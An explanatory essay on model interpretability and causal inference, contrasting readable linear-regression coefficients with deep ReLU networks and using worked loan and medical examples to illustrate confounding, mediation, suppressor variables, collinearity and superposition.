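# Interpretability of linear models and deep networks, and tracing cause and effect in complex algorithms

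## What it means to understand a model, and what it means to find a cause

In machine learning, a model is a function fitted to data. It combines one or more inputs with adjustable numbers, called parameters, to produce an output. A bank's model for scoring loan applications might take an applicant's income, age and home address and return a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of default. Instead of writing the rule by hand, developers choose the general form of the model and run a learning procedure on records of past loans. The procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to what past borrowers actually did. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) explains that the accuracy that matters is accuracy on cases from the same source that the procedure never used.

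Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model computes, or how it computes it. A linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. A deep network passes the inputs through several layers of weighted sums, each followed by a non-linear step. People usually describe linear regressions as interpretable and deep networks as black boxes, even though anyone with access to either model can print out all its parameters, so interpretability must be different from access.

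### Three questions about one loan model

Someone might ask three questions about the loan model. The first is what function it computes, meaning which score it gives each combination of income, age and address. The second is which intermediate steps it uses to compute that function. The third is what is true of the world behind the data, for instance whether a low income causes people to default.

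Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses a loan model to draw a similar division, adapted from David Marr's work on explanation in cognitive science. The what-question is about how the model maps inputs to outputs, and the how-question is about the states in between. Zednik supposes that a loan model might combine its inputs into learned categories that roughly match character traits such as "foolhardy". It could then give a high risk score to someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme, even though a bank clerk would notice nothing odd. An engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to find those categories, but the clerk who types in applications does not.

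Zednik adds a why-question about which regularity in the environment the function tracks. The illustration is an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to classify them correctly by the weather. We can also ask whether a regularity in the world is causal, because two things can regularly occur together without one causing the other.

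Most people cannot answer any of these questions just by having the model. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the assessor used in the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm alone would not be a sufficient explanation.

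Experiments also show that knowing a model's outputs can leave open how it produces them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and ran them through Gemma-3, a Google language model whose parameters are public. The applications in each pair differed only in a name, which was associated with either Black or White Americans. The model treated the two groups equally, both in approval rates and in its margin of confidence. But its activations (the values that its units take for a given input) differed between the groups, and the gap widened through almost all the layers. When the researchers multiplied the average difference by between 5 and 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction but few in the other. This shows that the network can act on this information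 when the difference is greatly amplified, but not that it does so with ordinary applications.

Even finding out what a model does is harder than it looks when the only method is to try inputs. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect after correction for multiple testing, but being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. Tests like these sample the function a model computes, and the results hold for requests in that form.

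A real lender best illustrates the question about the world. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 personal loans from a US platform whose model excludes race and gender, so changing an applicant's race while keeping every input the same cannot change the score. But loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The paper traces these gaps to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers checked this on a substitute model trained on the same inputs. They could not have found these errors by examining the function alone, without the repayment records.

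### Understanding a model, and understanding something with it

Räz distinguishes understanding *of* a model, where the object is the model itself, from understanding *with* a model, where the model is an instrument for understanding the system the data came from. A credit officer who can say how a model's credit score changes as income rises has some understanding of the model. An economist who uses the same model to study why households fall behind on their debts is seeking understanding with it.

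Räz's paper focuses on understanding the model itself, and specifically its function rather than its inner workings. On this account, people grasp a function to the extent that they can see how changing an input changes the output, or can picture the function's overall shape. The function may still be wrong about borrowers, so a person can understand a model thoroughly and learn only falsehoods about the world from it.

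Philosophers disagree about whether the reverse is possible, that is, whether people can learn about the world from a model that nobody understands well. Emily Sullivan argues that they can, provided that researchers can assess what she calls link uncertainty, which concerns the connection between the model and the phenomenon. Räz and Claus Beisbart have challenged the view that present understanding of such models is enough. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) gives a more technical argument that methods for interpreting models can support valid inferences about the world, but that without additional assumptions those inferences concern only associations. This restriction matters because most people who ask why borrowers default are asking about causes.

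### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

The level of association covers how seeing one thing should change one's expectation of another, such as whether past borrowers who paid 20% interest defaulted more often than those who paid 10%. The bank can answer this from its own loan records by comparing P(default | rate = 20%), the probability of default given that the rate was 20%, with P(default | rate = 10%). A model that predicts default from past loans works at this level.

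An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside to see what changes. For example, Pearl writes the share of borrowers who would default if the bank charged everybody 20% interest as P(default | do(rate = 20%)). This differs from the default rate among people who paid 20% in the bank's records, because the bank had already judged those people risky. Their shaky finances raised their interest rate and also made default more likely. A variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect is called a confounder. *Null importance* (2026) defines a variable as having no causal effect if the distribution of outcomes under "do" stays the same whatever value the variable is set to.

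Lenders can intervene by setting interest rates at random, and at least one has. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) randomised the rates in 58,000 offers mailed to former clients of a large South African lender. They drew two rates for each offer, one stated in the letter and another that the borrower learned of only after accepting. Because both rates were random, a client's finances could not have influenced them. Karlan and Zinman could therefore measure how the rate itself affects repayment by comparing borrowers who accepted the same offered rate but received different final rates, and learn what kind of client a high rate attracts by comparing borrowers who accepted different offered rates but received the same final rate.

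A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this same case had something been different. This borrower paid 20% and defaulted. Would the same borrower have repaid at 10%? Here even the experiment runs out, since each person gets one rate and the lender sees one outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (2023) meets the same obstacle in studying how applicants respond to the rates on offer, and uses the standard name for it, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". (It also describes randomised trials in loan pricing as infeasible, for reasons of regulation, ethics and cost. As a general statement that is too strong, given what happened in South Africa.)

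Evidence at one level does not by itself answer a question at a higher level. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a precise version of this rule. For almost any system of causes, there is another system that would produce exactly the same evidence at the lower level but give a different answer at the higher one. Here "almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

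An invented medical example shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
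| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without it and died, how many would it have saved? | About 2% |

Resistance is the confounder here. It causes the symptom that leads doctors to prescribe the drug, and it also keeps patients alive. The drug therefore appears to save lives in the records, even though it would kill people if everyone took it. The doctors in the example are doing their job well, but it would be a mistake to treat their records as data from a trial.

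The step from intervention to counterfactual is less familiar, but an example adapted from the same paper illustrates it. Suppose a lender picks half its borrowers at random, phones them with a payment reminder, and finds that exactly half repay in each group. One explanation is that the calls had no effect on anyone. Another is that half the borrowers are forgetful and repay only if someone calls, while the other half take offence and repay only if left alone. The experiment would produce the same results in both cases, however many borrowers it included. But if a borrower got a call and defaulted, the first explanation implies that this person would have defaulted anyway, while the second implies that the call caused the default.

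An answer is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. The trial does not identify what would have happened to the borrower without the call, and the bank's records alone do not identify the effect of interest rates. Assumptions can make an answer identifiable. For example, if we assume the bank recorded everything that influenced both its rates and its borrowers' defaults, an analyst could compare borrowers who were alike in all those respects but paid different rates. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat the need for assumptions of this kind, beyond those that associations require, as part of what causal inference is.

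Such assumptions are doubtful in ordinary loan data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses 372,346 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it approves the loan and the applicant accepts the terms. Some applicants decline because a competitor has made them an offer, which the bank may never learn about. If these applicants also differ from those who accept in how likely they are to default, the bank's existing loans are a misleading guide to the default risk of other applicants.

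### Causing a score and causing a default

"His low income caused his bad score" is a claim about a piece of software, although it sounds similar to "low income causes default", which is a claim about people's lives. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes these claims by giving each feature two variables, one for the true property of the person and one for the value plugged into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change the plugged-in value without changing the person. The only causal fact needed to interpret the result is that the algorithm's inputs cause its output.

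This makes claims about the score easy to test. An analyst can enter a higher income, leave the other inputs unchanged, and run the model again. If the model involves no randomness, or the analyst fixes the random draws, the rerun also answers a counterfactual question about what this applicant's score would have been with that income. The rule about levels doesn't prevent this, because it applies to people who have only data from a system. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, anyone who has the causal mechanisms can simulate them to answer questions at any level. An analyst with a trained model has the complete mechanism that produces the score, but no one has the complete mechanisms that determine what a borrower does.

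The Court of Justice of the European Union had roughly this kind of rerun in mind when it suggested that a company might tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Knowing this helps the customer contest a refusal, but it does not show whether the customer would have paid the bill.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) warns that the effect of changing a model's input does not, in general, indicate a cause in real life. A loan model might, for example, lower an applicant's score for each recent call to a debt-advice line. Setting the number of calls to zero would improve the score on every rerun. But people call because they have money trouble, so stopping them from calling would take away the advice without reducing their debts.

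## What the coefficients of a linear regression show, and what they do not

A linear regression computes its output from a short formula:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the inputs, each w is the coefficient of one input, and b, the intercept, is the output when every input is zero. Suppose a lender wants to predict how many days late a borrower's payments will be in total over the coming year. It knows the borrower's annual income in thousands of euros and the number of payments missed last year, and it has records of four past borrowers.

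| Income | Missed payments | Days late | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 21 | 22 | −1 |
| 40 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 40 | 2 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The predictions come from f = 20 − 0.4 × income + 5 × missed payments. The lender's software finds these three numbers by least squares, which means it chooses the values that give the smallest sum of squared errors, here 4. Any other choice gives a larger sum. For example, changing the 5 to 6 raises it to 12. Squaring makes errors in both directions count alike, and it makes one large error count more than several small ones with the same total.

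Four borrowers are far too few for a real model, but they make the arithmetic easy to check.

### Why people find the formula readable

Räz names four properties that make linear models interpretable, one of which is geometrical. If we plot income and missed payments on the horizontal axes and predicted lateness on the vertical axis, all the predictions lie on a tilted plane. We can't draw the equivalent surface for more than two inputs, but Räz finds it implausible that this alone makes a model uninterpretable.

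The parameters of a linear regression also directly describe the model's behaviour. The coefficient −0.4 stored in the lender's file is exactly how much the prediction changes when income rises by €1,000. The weights of a deep network have no such simple relation to its output.

Linear models are also additive, so each input makes its own contribution whatever the other inputs are. For a borrower with an income of 30 and three missed payments, the prediction is 20 − 12 + 15 = 23 days, and the 15 days for missed payments would be the same at any income. (Some models keep this property but let each contribution follow a curve.)

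Finally, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. An extra €1,000 lowers the prediction by 0.4 days for someone who earns €20,000 and for someone who earns €90,000. Räz points out that only linear models have this property, and that it lets people infer a model's global behaviour from its local behaviour. Someone who couldn't see the lender's formula could work out all of it by submitting three applications. With no missed payments, incomes of €20,000 and €21,000 give predictions of 12 and 11.6 days, and an income of €20,000 with one missed payment gives 17 days. A linear model with a hundred inputs would take 101 applications. There is no such shortcut for the language models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested.

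The property that makes the model so easy to query also limits what it can represent. In the table, two missed payments go with 8 more days of lateness among the borrowers who earn €20,000, and with 12 more among those who earn €40,000. A linear model must use the same number for both groups, and least squares gives 10. The resulting function is clear, but its predictions are slightly wrong for all four borrowers.

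### Lipton's objections

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) disputes the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton grants linear models one clear advantage, that people understand how the fitting works and can prove that it reaches a unique solution. Otherwise, whether linear models are more interpretable depends on what people mean by interpretable.

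If interpretability means that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, a linear model with enough inputs is not interpretable, and a compact neural network might do better. Räz accepts this but replies that interpretability comes in degrees and falls as the number of inputs grows, whatever the kind of model. Both seem right, since Lipton compares a large linear model with a small network, while Räz asks what happens to each kind of model as it grows. Nobody can picture the effect of ten thousand coefficients at once, but anyone can still look up how a large linear model's output changes when one particular input changes.

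Lipton's next objection is that linear models often need inputs heavily engineered by hand to be about as accurate as deep networks, which can often work on raw or lightly processed data. A coefficient is of little use to someone who can't tell what its engineered input means. Lipton cites earlier joint work on clinical records, in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with heavily engineered inputs.

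The last objection is that coefficients are fragile. In Lipton's example, the coefficient of vaccination in a model of flu risk might be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Räz accepts the substance of these last two objections but holds that they concern using a model to understand the world, not understanding the model itself. This is persuasive for the flu example. The two regressions compute different functions, each easy to read, and their coefficients conflict only when someone takes both as statements about the vaccine.

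The reply works less well for engineered inputs. Suppose a lender's model uses the ratio of debt to income as an input. For an applicant with €10,000 of debt, a rise in income from €20,000 to €21,000 lowers the ratio by about 0.024, but a rise from €40,000 to €41,000 lowers it by only about 0.006. So the same €1,000 raise changes the model's output about four times as much in the first case, even though the model is linear in the ratio. The fourth property therefore does not hold for an applicant who wants to know what a raise would do. This follows from the function itself, whatever is true of borrowers.

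### The same coefficient under two causal stories

A change that raises a borrower's credit score does not necessarily make repayment more likely, even when the model's coefficients are easy to read. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. One of FICO's inputs is the ratio of debt to credit limit, so borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher limits without changing their spending.

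Four more invented borrowers illustrate how far a coefficient can be from an effect. Here x is the interest rate, in percentage points above the lender's lowest rate, z is the number of other debts the borrower has, and y is the number of days late.

| Rate above the lowest (x) | Other debts (z) | Days late (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 |

Every row satisfies y = 2x + 3z, so a regression on both inputs gives coefficients of 2 and 3 with no error. If the analyst leaves out z, the coefficient of x rises from 2 to 3.5. Borrowers on the lowest rate are 3 days late on average, and borrowers on a rate two points higher are 10 days late, a difference of 3.5 days per point.

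The difference arises because borrowers with higher rates also have more debts, on average 2 instead of 1. That is half a debt more per percentage point, and each extra debt goes with 3 more days of lateness, so the regression on x alone gives 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Economists call the extra 1.5 the omitted-variable bias. In general, it equals the coefficient of the omitted variable in the longer regression multiplied by the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included one (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), which also uses the older name "Cochran's formula", notes that the result is purely linear algebra. It therefore holds regardless of what causes what, and "bias" is an accurate term only if the longer regression answers the question being asked.

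The rule also explains how the flu coefficient can change sign. Suppose vaccination lowers a person's risk by 2 points and old age raises it by 5. If the share of old people is 60 percentage points higher among the vaccinated, a regression that leaves out age gives vaccination a coefficient of −2 + 5 × 0.6 = +1.

Now suppose the lender wants to know what would happen if it raised everybody's rate by one point. One possibility is that borrowers already had the other debts when the lender set their rates. The lender saw the debts and charged more, and the debts also made people pay late. The debts are then a confounder, and raising the rate would add 2 days. The figure of 3.5 is too high because it includes lateness that the debts caused.

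In the other story, the rate came first, and borrowers on high rates took out other loans to keep up with their payments, on average half a loan per point. The other debts are then a mediator, a variable through which x affects y. Raising the rate by a point would add 3.5 days, and 2 is only the part of that effect that does not go through the other debts.

Both stories fit the same four rows, and both give the same coefficients however many such rows the lender collects. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) makes the general point that mediation and confounding are statistically identical, and that people can tell them apart only on conceptual grounds. The dates of the loans would help here, but they are extra information. If something else that the lender did not record influences both rates and lateness, neither 2 nor 3.5 is necessarily the size of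 any effect.

### Confounder or mediator in real data

Social scientists sometimes try to avoid choosing control variables, the inputs included only to adjust for them, by fitting a regression for every possible combination and reporting the whole spread of estimates. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with data on a job-training programme, where the estimated effect on earnings runs from about −$8,500 to +$1,700, depending on the controls. The instability comes from regressions that leave out what people earned before the programme. People tend to enter such programmes when they are earning little, so without that control their low pay is counted as an effect of the training. When Okubo treats earlier earnings as a confounder, the coefficients are close to +$1,000. Experimental results are compatible with this reading once the experimental and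 regression estimates concern the same population.

That case is fairly easy, because earnings before the programme can't be a result of it. Okubo's other example, the effect of union membership on wages, is harder. Occupation may influence both whether someone joins a union and what they earn, which would make it a confounder. But joining a union may also lead people into different occupations, which would make occupation a mediator. Across all combinations of controls, a fifth of the estimates are negative, and the finding does not meet the usual standard of robustness.

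Okubo then writes down seven sets of causal assumptions and keeps only the regressions that each set justifies. Six sets lead to a positive and statistically significant estimate. In the seventh, occupation is a confounder before people join a union and a mediator afterwards, and no choice of controls in the data identifies the effect. So the spread that looked like weak evidence came largely from mixing answers to different questions. But the analysis can't show which set of assumptions is right, because whether a control is a confounder is, as Okubo puts it, a claim about the world and not about the data.

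### Reading several coefficients from one regression

Even when an analyst has chosen the right inputs for one coefficient, the others need not be effects of the same kind. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) describe the mistake of treating them as if they were. They named it after the table where medical papers usually print their regression results. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. They suppose that age influences smoking, that age and smoking both influence the chance of infection, and that all three influence stroke. To remove the confounding, the researchers in the study fit a logistic regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age.

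Under those assumptions, the coefficient of HIV reflects its total effect. The coefficient of smoking leaves out any harm that smoking does by making HIV infection more likely, because the regression compares people with the same HIV status. The coefficient of age leaves out any effect that works through smoking or HIV. A reader who sees the coefficients side by side will probably take all three for total effects.

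An unrecorded variable that influences both smoking and stroke, perhaps stress, would cause further problems. The coefficient of HIV would still be sound, because stress is linked to infection only through smoking, which is in the regression. But stress would confound the coefficient of smoking. It would also distort the coefficient of age, because age and stress both influence smoking, which makes smoking a collider (a variable with two causes). Among people who smoke equally, those whose age makes smoking less likely will tend to be more stressed. Adjusting for smoking therefore creates an association between age and stress, and through stress between age and stroke.

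The underlying difficulty is that a single regression adjusts each input for all the others, even though different inputs need different adjustments (*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*). *Reflection on modern methods* therefore advises that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model.

When the world itself is a linear system, Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, gives the exact condition under which a coefficient equals the part of an input's effect that does not pass through any other input in the regression. Shimokawa proves that the two can differ even when the other inputs block every route between cause and outcome except the one of interest.

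An invented example shows the trap. Each extra point of interest adds one unit to a borrower's monthly shortfall, and each unit of shortfall adds one day of lateness. Each unit of shortfall also leads to one more call to a debt-advice line, but the calls themselves change nothing. The effect of the rate is therefore one day per point. Yet if chance adds as much variation to the calls as to the shortfall, including the number of calls in the regression cuts the coefficient of the rate to 0.5. Because the regression leaves out the shortfall and the calls are a noisy measure of it, half of the rate's effect is attributed to the calls. An analyst who adds every available input "to be safe" can easily make this mistake.

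### When two inputs nearly coincide

Coefficients can also be unreliable when two inputs contain the same information. Suppose a lender records each borrower's income twice, once from the application form and once from payslips. If the two figures always agree, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. Coefficients of −0.4 and 0 give the same predictions as −0.2 and −0.2, or 9.6 and −10.

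In practice the two income figures will differ slightly, and least squares will return a single answer, but that answer may depend on very few cases. Suppose the figures agree for every borrower except one, whose payslips show €100 more than the form. Incomes are in thousands of euros, so the difference is 0.1. If that borrower pays one day later, the payslip coefficient rises by 10 and the form coefficient falls by 10, because a difference of 0.1 must be multiplied by 10 to add one day. The predictions for all other borrowers stay the same.

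Statisticians call this collinearity. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a brain-imaging paper whose models were fitted to responses to only 96 images, says that collinearity makes the weights less stable but does not reduce a model's performance. Good predictions therefore don't show that the coefficients are trustworthy, nor do they guarantee accurate predictions for unusual applicants. With coefficients of 9.6 and −10, someone whose payslips show €5,000 more than the form gets a prediction 50 days lower than someone who reports the same income on the form and has matching payslips.

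### A large coefficient on an irrelevant input

An input can have a stable coefficient, estimated from plenty of data, and still have nothing to do with the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* with an example that needs only subtraction.

Two sensors record activity from a person's head. The first picks up the brain signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only d. So x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, and the target is y = s. The signal and the disturbance are independent. If each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases.

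| s | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The second sensor is useless by itself, because x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the signal is. The first sensor determines the signal only half the time, and otherwise reads 0. The signal is exactly x₁ − x₂, so the best linear model has coefficients of 1 and −1. These are equal in magnitude, even though only the first sensor's reading depends on the signal.

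An input like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target, but the model uses it to cancel noise in another input. Its coefficient can be larger than that of the informative input. Haufe and colleagues construct an example with two sensors, where the informative one has a correlation of 0.83 with the target and the other has a correlation of 0.04. The optimal classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

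Suppressors also occur in ordinary medical data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can detect the disease better by correcting each reading for age. Age then gets a nonzero coefficient, and a doctor could easily mistake this for evidence that older people are more or less likely to have the disease.

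Such examples refute the idea that a linear model's coefficients list the inputs related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) takes them to refute the widespread view that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes too far if the question is what function the model computes. The coefficient of −1 describes that function exactly, since raising x₂ by one lowers the output by one.

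### The remedy of Haufe and colleagues

To get that list, Haufe and colleagues compute each input's covariance with the model's output instead of looking at its coefficient. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. When both average zero, as here, it is the average of their product. For the first sensor, the products of x₁ and the output in the four cases are 2, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1. For the second sensor, the suppressor, they are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0, so it is left off the list.

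In general, if w is the list of coefficients and Σ is the table of covariances among the inputs, the calculation is

a = Σw / Var(f)

where Var(f), the variance of the output, only rescales the result. In the example Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so w = (1, −1) gives a = (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call a the activation pattern. (These are brain activations, not the values inside a network.) The coefficients show how to combine the sensors to extract the signal, while the pattern shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each sensor. They prove that each linear model has exactly one such pattern. The coefficients are proportional to it when the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, which they say hardly ever happens in brain recordings.

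The pattern used as a remedy measures how each sensor covaries with the output, whereas the coefficients show how the output changes when a sensor changes. Suppose we add a third sensor that records the signal plus its own noise. Its coefficient in the exact model is 0, because the first two sensors already recover the signal perfectly. But its covariance with the output is 1, the same as the first sensor's. Someone who took the pattern for a description of the function would wrongly conclude that changing the third sensor changes the output.

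When a model is fitted by ordinary least squares, its errors are uncorrelated with every input, so each input has the same covariance with the model's output as with the target. The analyst could therefore get the same pattern without fitting a regression, by comparing each input with the target separately. The pattern shows only associations in the data. In the lending example, it would highlight the calls to the debt-advice line, which are associated with late payment but do not cause it.

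*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the remedy to non-linear models. A non-linear model has no single list of coefficients to convert, so the method first fits a linear approximation around one case and then computes the pattern from the data near that case. Both the approximation and the pattern can change from one case to the next. Suppressors have also become a standard test for methods that score the inputs of non-linear models.

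## How a deep network transforms its inputs, and why the result is hard to query

In each layer of a deep network, every unit computes its own weighted sum z, applies the non-linear step, and passes the result to the units of the next layer. One common non-linear step is ReLU (rectified linear unit), written max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged.

A network with two such units already behaves very differently from a regression:

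h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose a lender uses this network to check applications. The input x₁ is 1 if the applicant's form mentions a second job, x₂ is 1 if the bank statements show one, and each is 0 otherwise.

| Form (x₁) | Statements (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

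The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so the network flags applications in which the two documents disagree.

Mentioning a second job on the form raises the output by 1 if the statements show no such job and lowers it by 1 if they do, so no single coefficient can describe its effect. A linear regression fitted to the four rows by least squares gives both inputs a coefficient of 0 and always predicts 0.5. The zeros are correct as averages, but they don't mean the inputs are irrelevant, because changing either input changes the output in every row.

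The shortcut that recovers a two-input linear model from three queries also fails here. The first three rows fit y = x₁ + x₂, which predicts 2 for the last row, but the network outputs 0.

Every part of the network is visible. x₁ enters both units with a weight of 1, and the output adds h₁ and subtracts twice h₂. So x₁ reaches the output by two routes, with a weight of 1 × 1 = 1 through h₁ and 1 × (−2) = −2 through h₂. When only h₁ is above zero, only the first route is open and the effect of x₁ is +1. When both units are above zero, both routes are open and the effect is 1 − 2 = −1. Which routes are open depends on the values of both x₁ and x₂, so it can't be read from the weights alone.

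The non-linear step causes all of this. Without it, the formula would be (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂, a linear model. A network with a hundred layers would also reduce to a linear model if it had no non-linear steps.

This network keeps only one of the four properties that Räz credits to linear models, the geometrical one. Its output depends only on the total x₁ + x₂, rising from 0 to 1 as the total goes from 0 to 1 and then falling again, so the surface is a ridge. Anyone who can picture the ridge understands the function completely. A non-linear network can therefore be easy to understand, but networks become harder to understand as they get larger.

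### A different linear formula in each region

The inputs might also be fractions, for example if software reads each document and returns the probability that it shows a second job. The network then applies one of three linear formulas, depending on which units are above zero.

| Total x₁ + x₂ | Units above zero | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | y = 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | h₁ | y = x₁ + x₂ |
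| Above 1 | h₁ and h₂ | y = 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

Each unit in a ReLU network passes on its weighted sum if that sum is above zero, and otherwise outputs zero. Inputs that produce the same pattern of active and inactive units form a region, within which the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The formula changes at the region's edge.

A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible patterns. The example has four, but one never occurs because h₂ cannot be above zero while h₁ is at zero. A network with 300 units has more possible patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of them will not occur either, but depth allows a great many others to occur.

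Stacking copies of the example network shows why. As the total goes from 0 to 2, y rises to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two linear pieces. Doubling y makes it run from 0 to 2 and back, so it can serve as the total for a second copy of the network. The second copy's output rises and falls twice, which makes four pieces, and a third copy makes eight. Ten copies contain 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces. If all 20 units were in one layer and read the same total, they could produce at most 21 pieces, because each unit adds at most one bend. This is an extreme case, and a trained network need not fold its inputs this regularly.

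*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a single run of the network identifies the region an input falls in, so finding the formula for that input is easy however many regions there are. Working out why the network did not give some other output can be much harder. The paper's method moves from one region to the next until it finds one that contains the other output. That may be the first region it tries, but in the worst case it has to list them all, and the number of steps can double with each added unit.

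A gradient lists the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Inside a region, it consists of the coefficients of that region's formula. At (1, 1) the example network has a gradient of (−1, −1), which is correct for small changes. Extending it to (0, 0) would give a predicted output of 2, but the true output is 0. At (1, 0) the network has no gradient, because that point is on the crest of the ridge, where the slope is +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Methods that turn gradients into a score for each input have to deal with both problems.

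Language models are even further from a single formula. Most are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes this architecture. A transformer contains layers like those above, although many recent ones use a different non-linear step from ReLU. It also contains attention, which mixes information from different positions in the text. The network computes the weights for this mixing from the text, then multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the text. The result is generally not linear even over a small region, so a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one input.

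### What a single unit stands for

A function's intermediate steps might be readable, as they are in the example, even when the function as a whole is hard to describe. With inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ counts the documents that show a second job, and h₂ is 1 only if both do. An engineer could label the units "count" and "both" and would then know how the network reaches its answer.

Barez and colleagues describe early studies that found units like these in recurrent networks, an older design for processing text. Individual units tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many units, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several things that people would consider unrelated. Under the survey's definition, a unit is polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects what the model does in connection with each of those things.

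Distributed representations would explain polysemantic units. In a distributed representation, a pattern across several units encodes a feature, such as "this text is in French". Suppose legal text adds (1, 1) to the activations of two units, and French text adds (1, −1). A French legal text then gives (2, 0). Each unit responds to both features, so neither unit has a sensible label. Both features can still be recovered, because half the sum of the two activations shows whether the text is legal, and half the difference shows whether it is French. To reverse Gemma's mortgage decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann likewise added a pattern across many units.

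Superposition is the storage of more features than there are units. The next example fits three features into two units. Legal text adds 1 to the first unit, French adds 1 to the second, and computer code subtracts 1 from both. The following layer estimates the strength of each feature as

legal = max(0, u₁), French = max(0, u₂), code = max(0, −(u₁ + u₂)/2)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two activations.

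| Text | u₁ | u₂ | Legal | French | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and legal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| French and code | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

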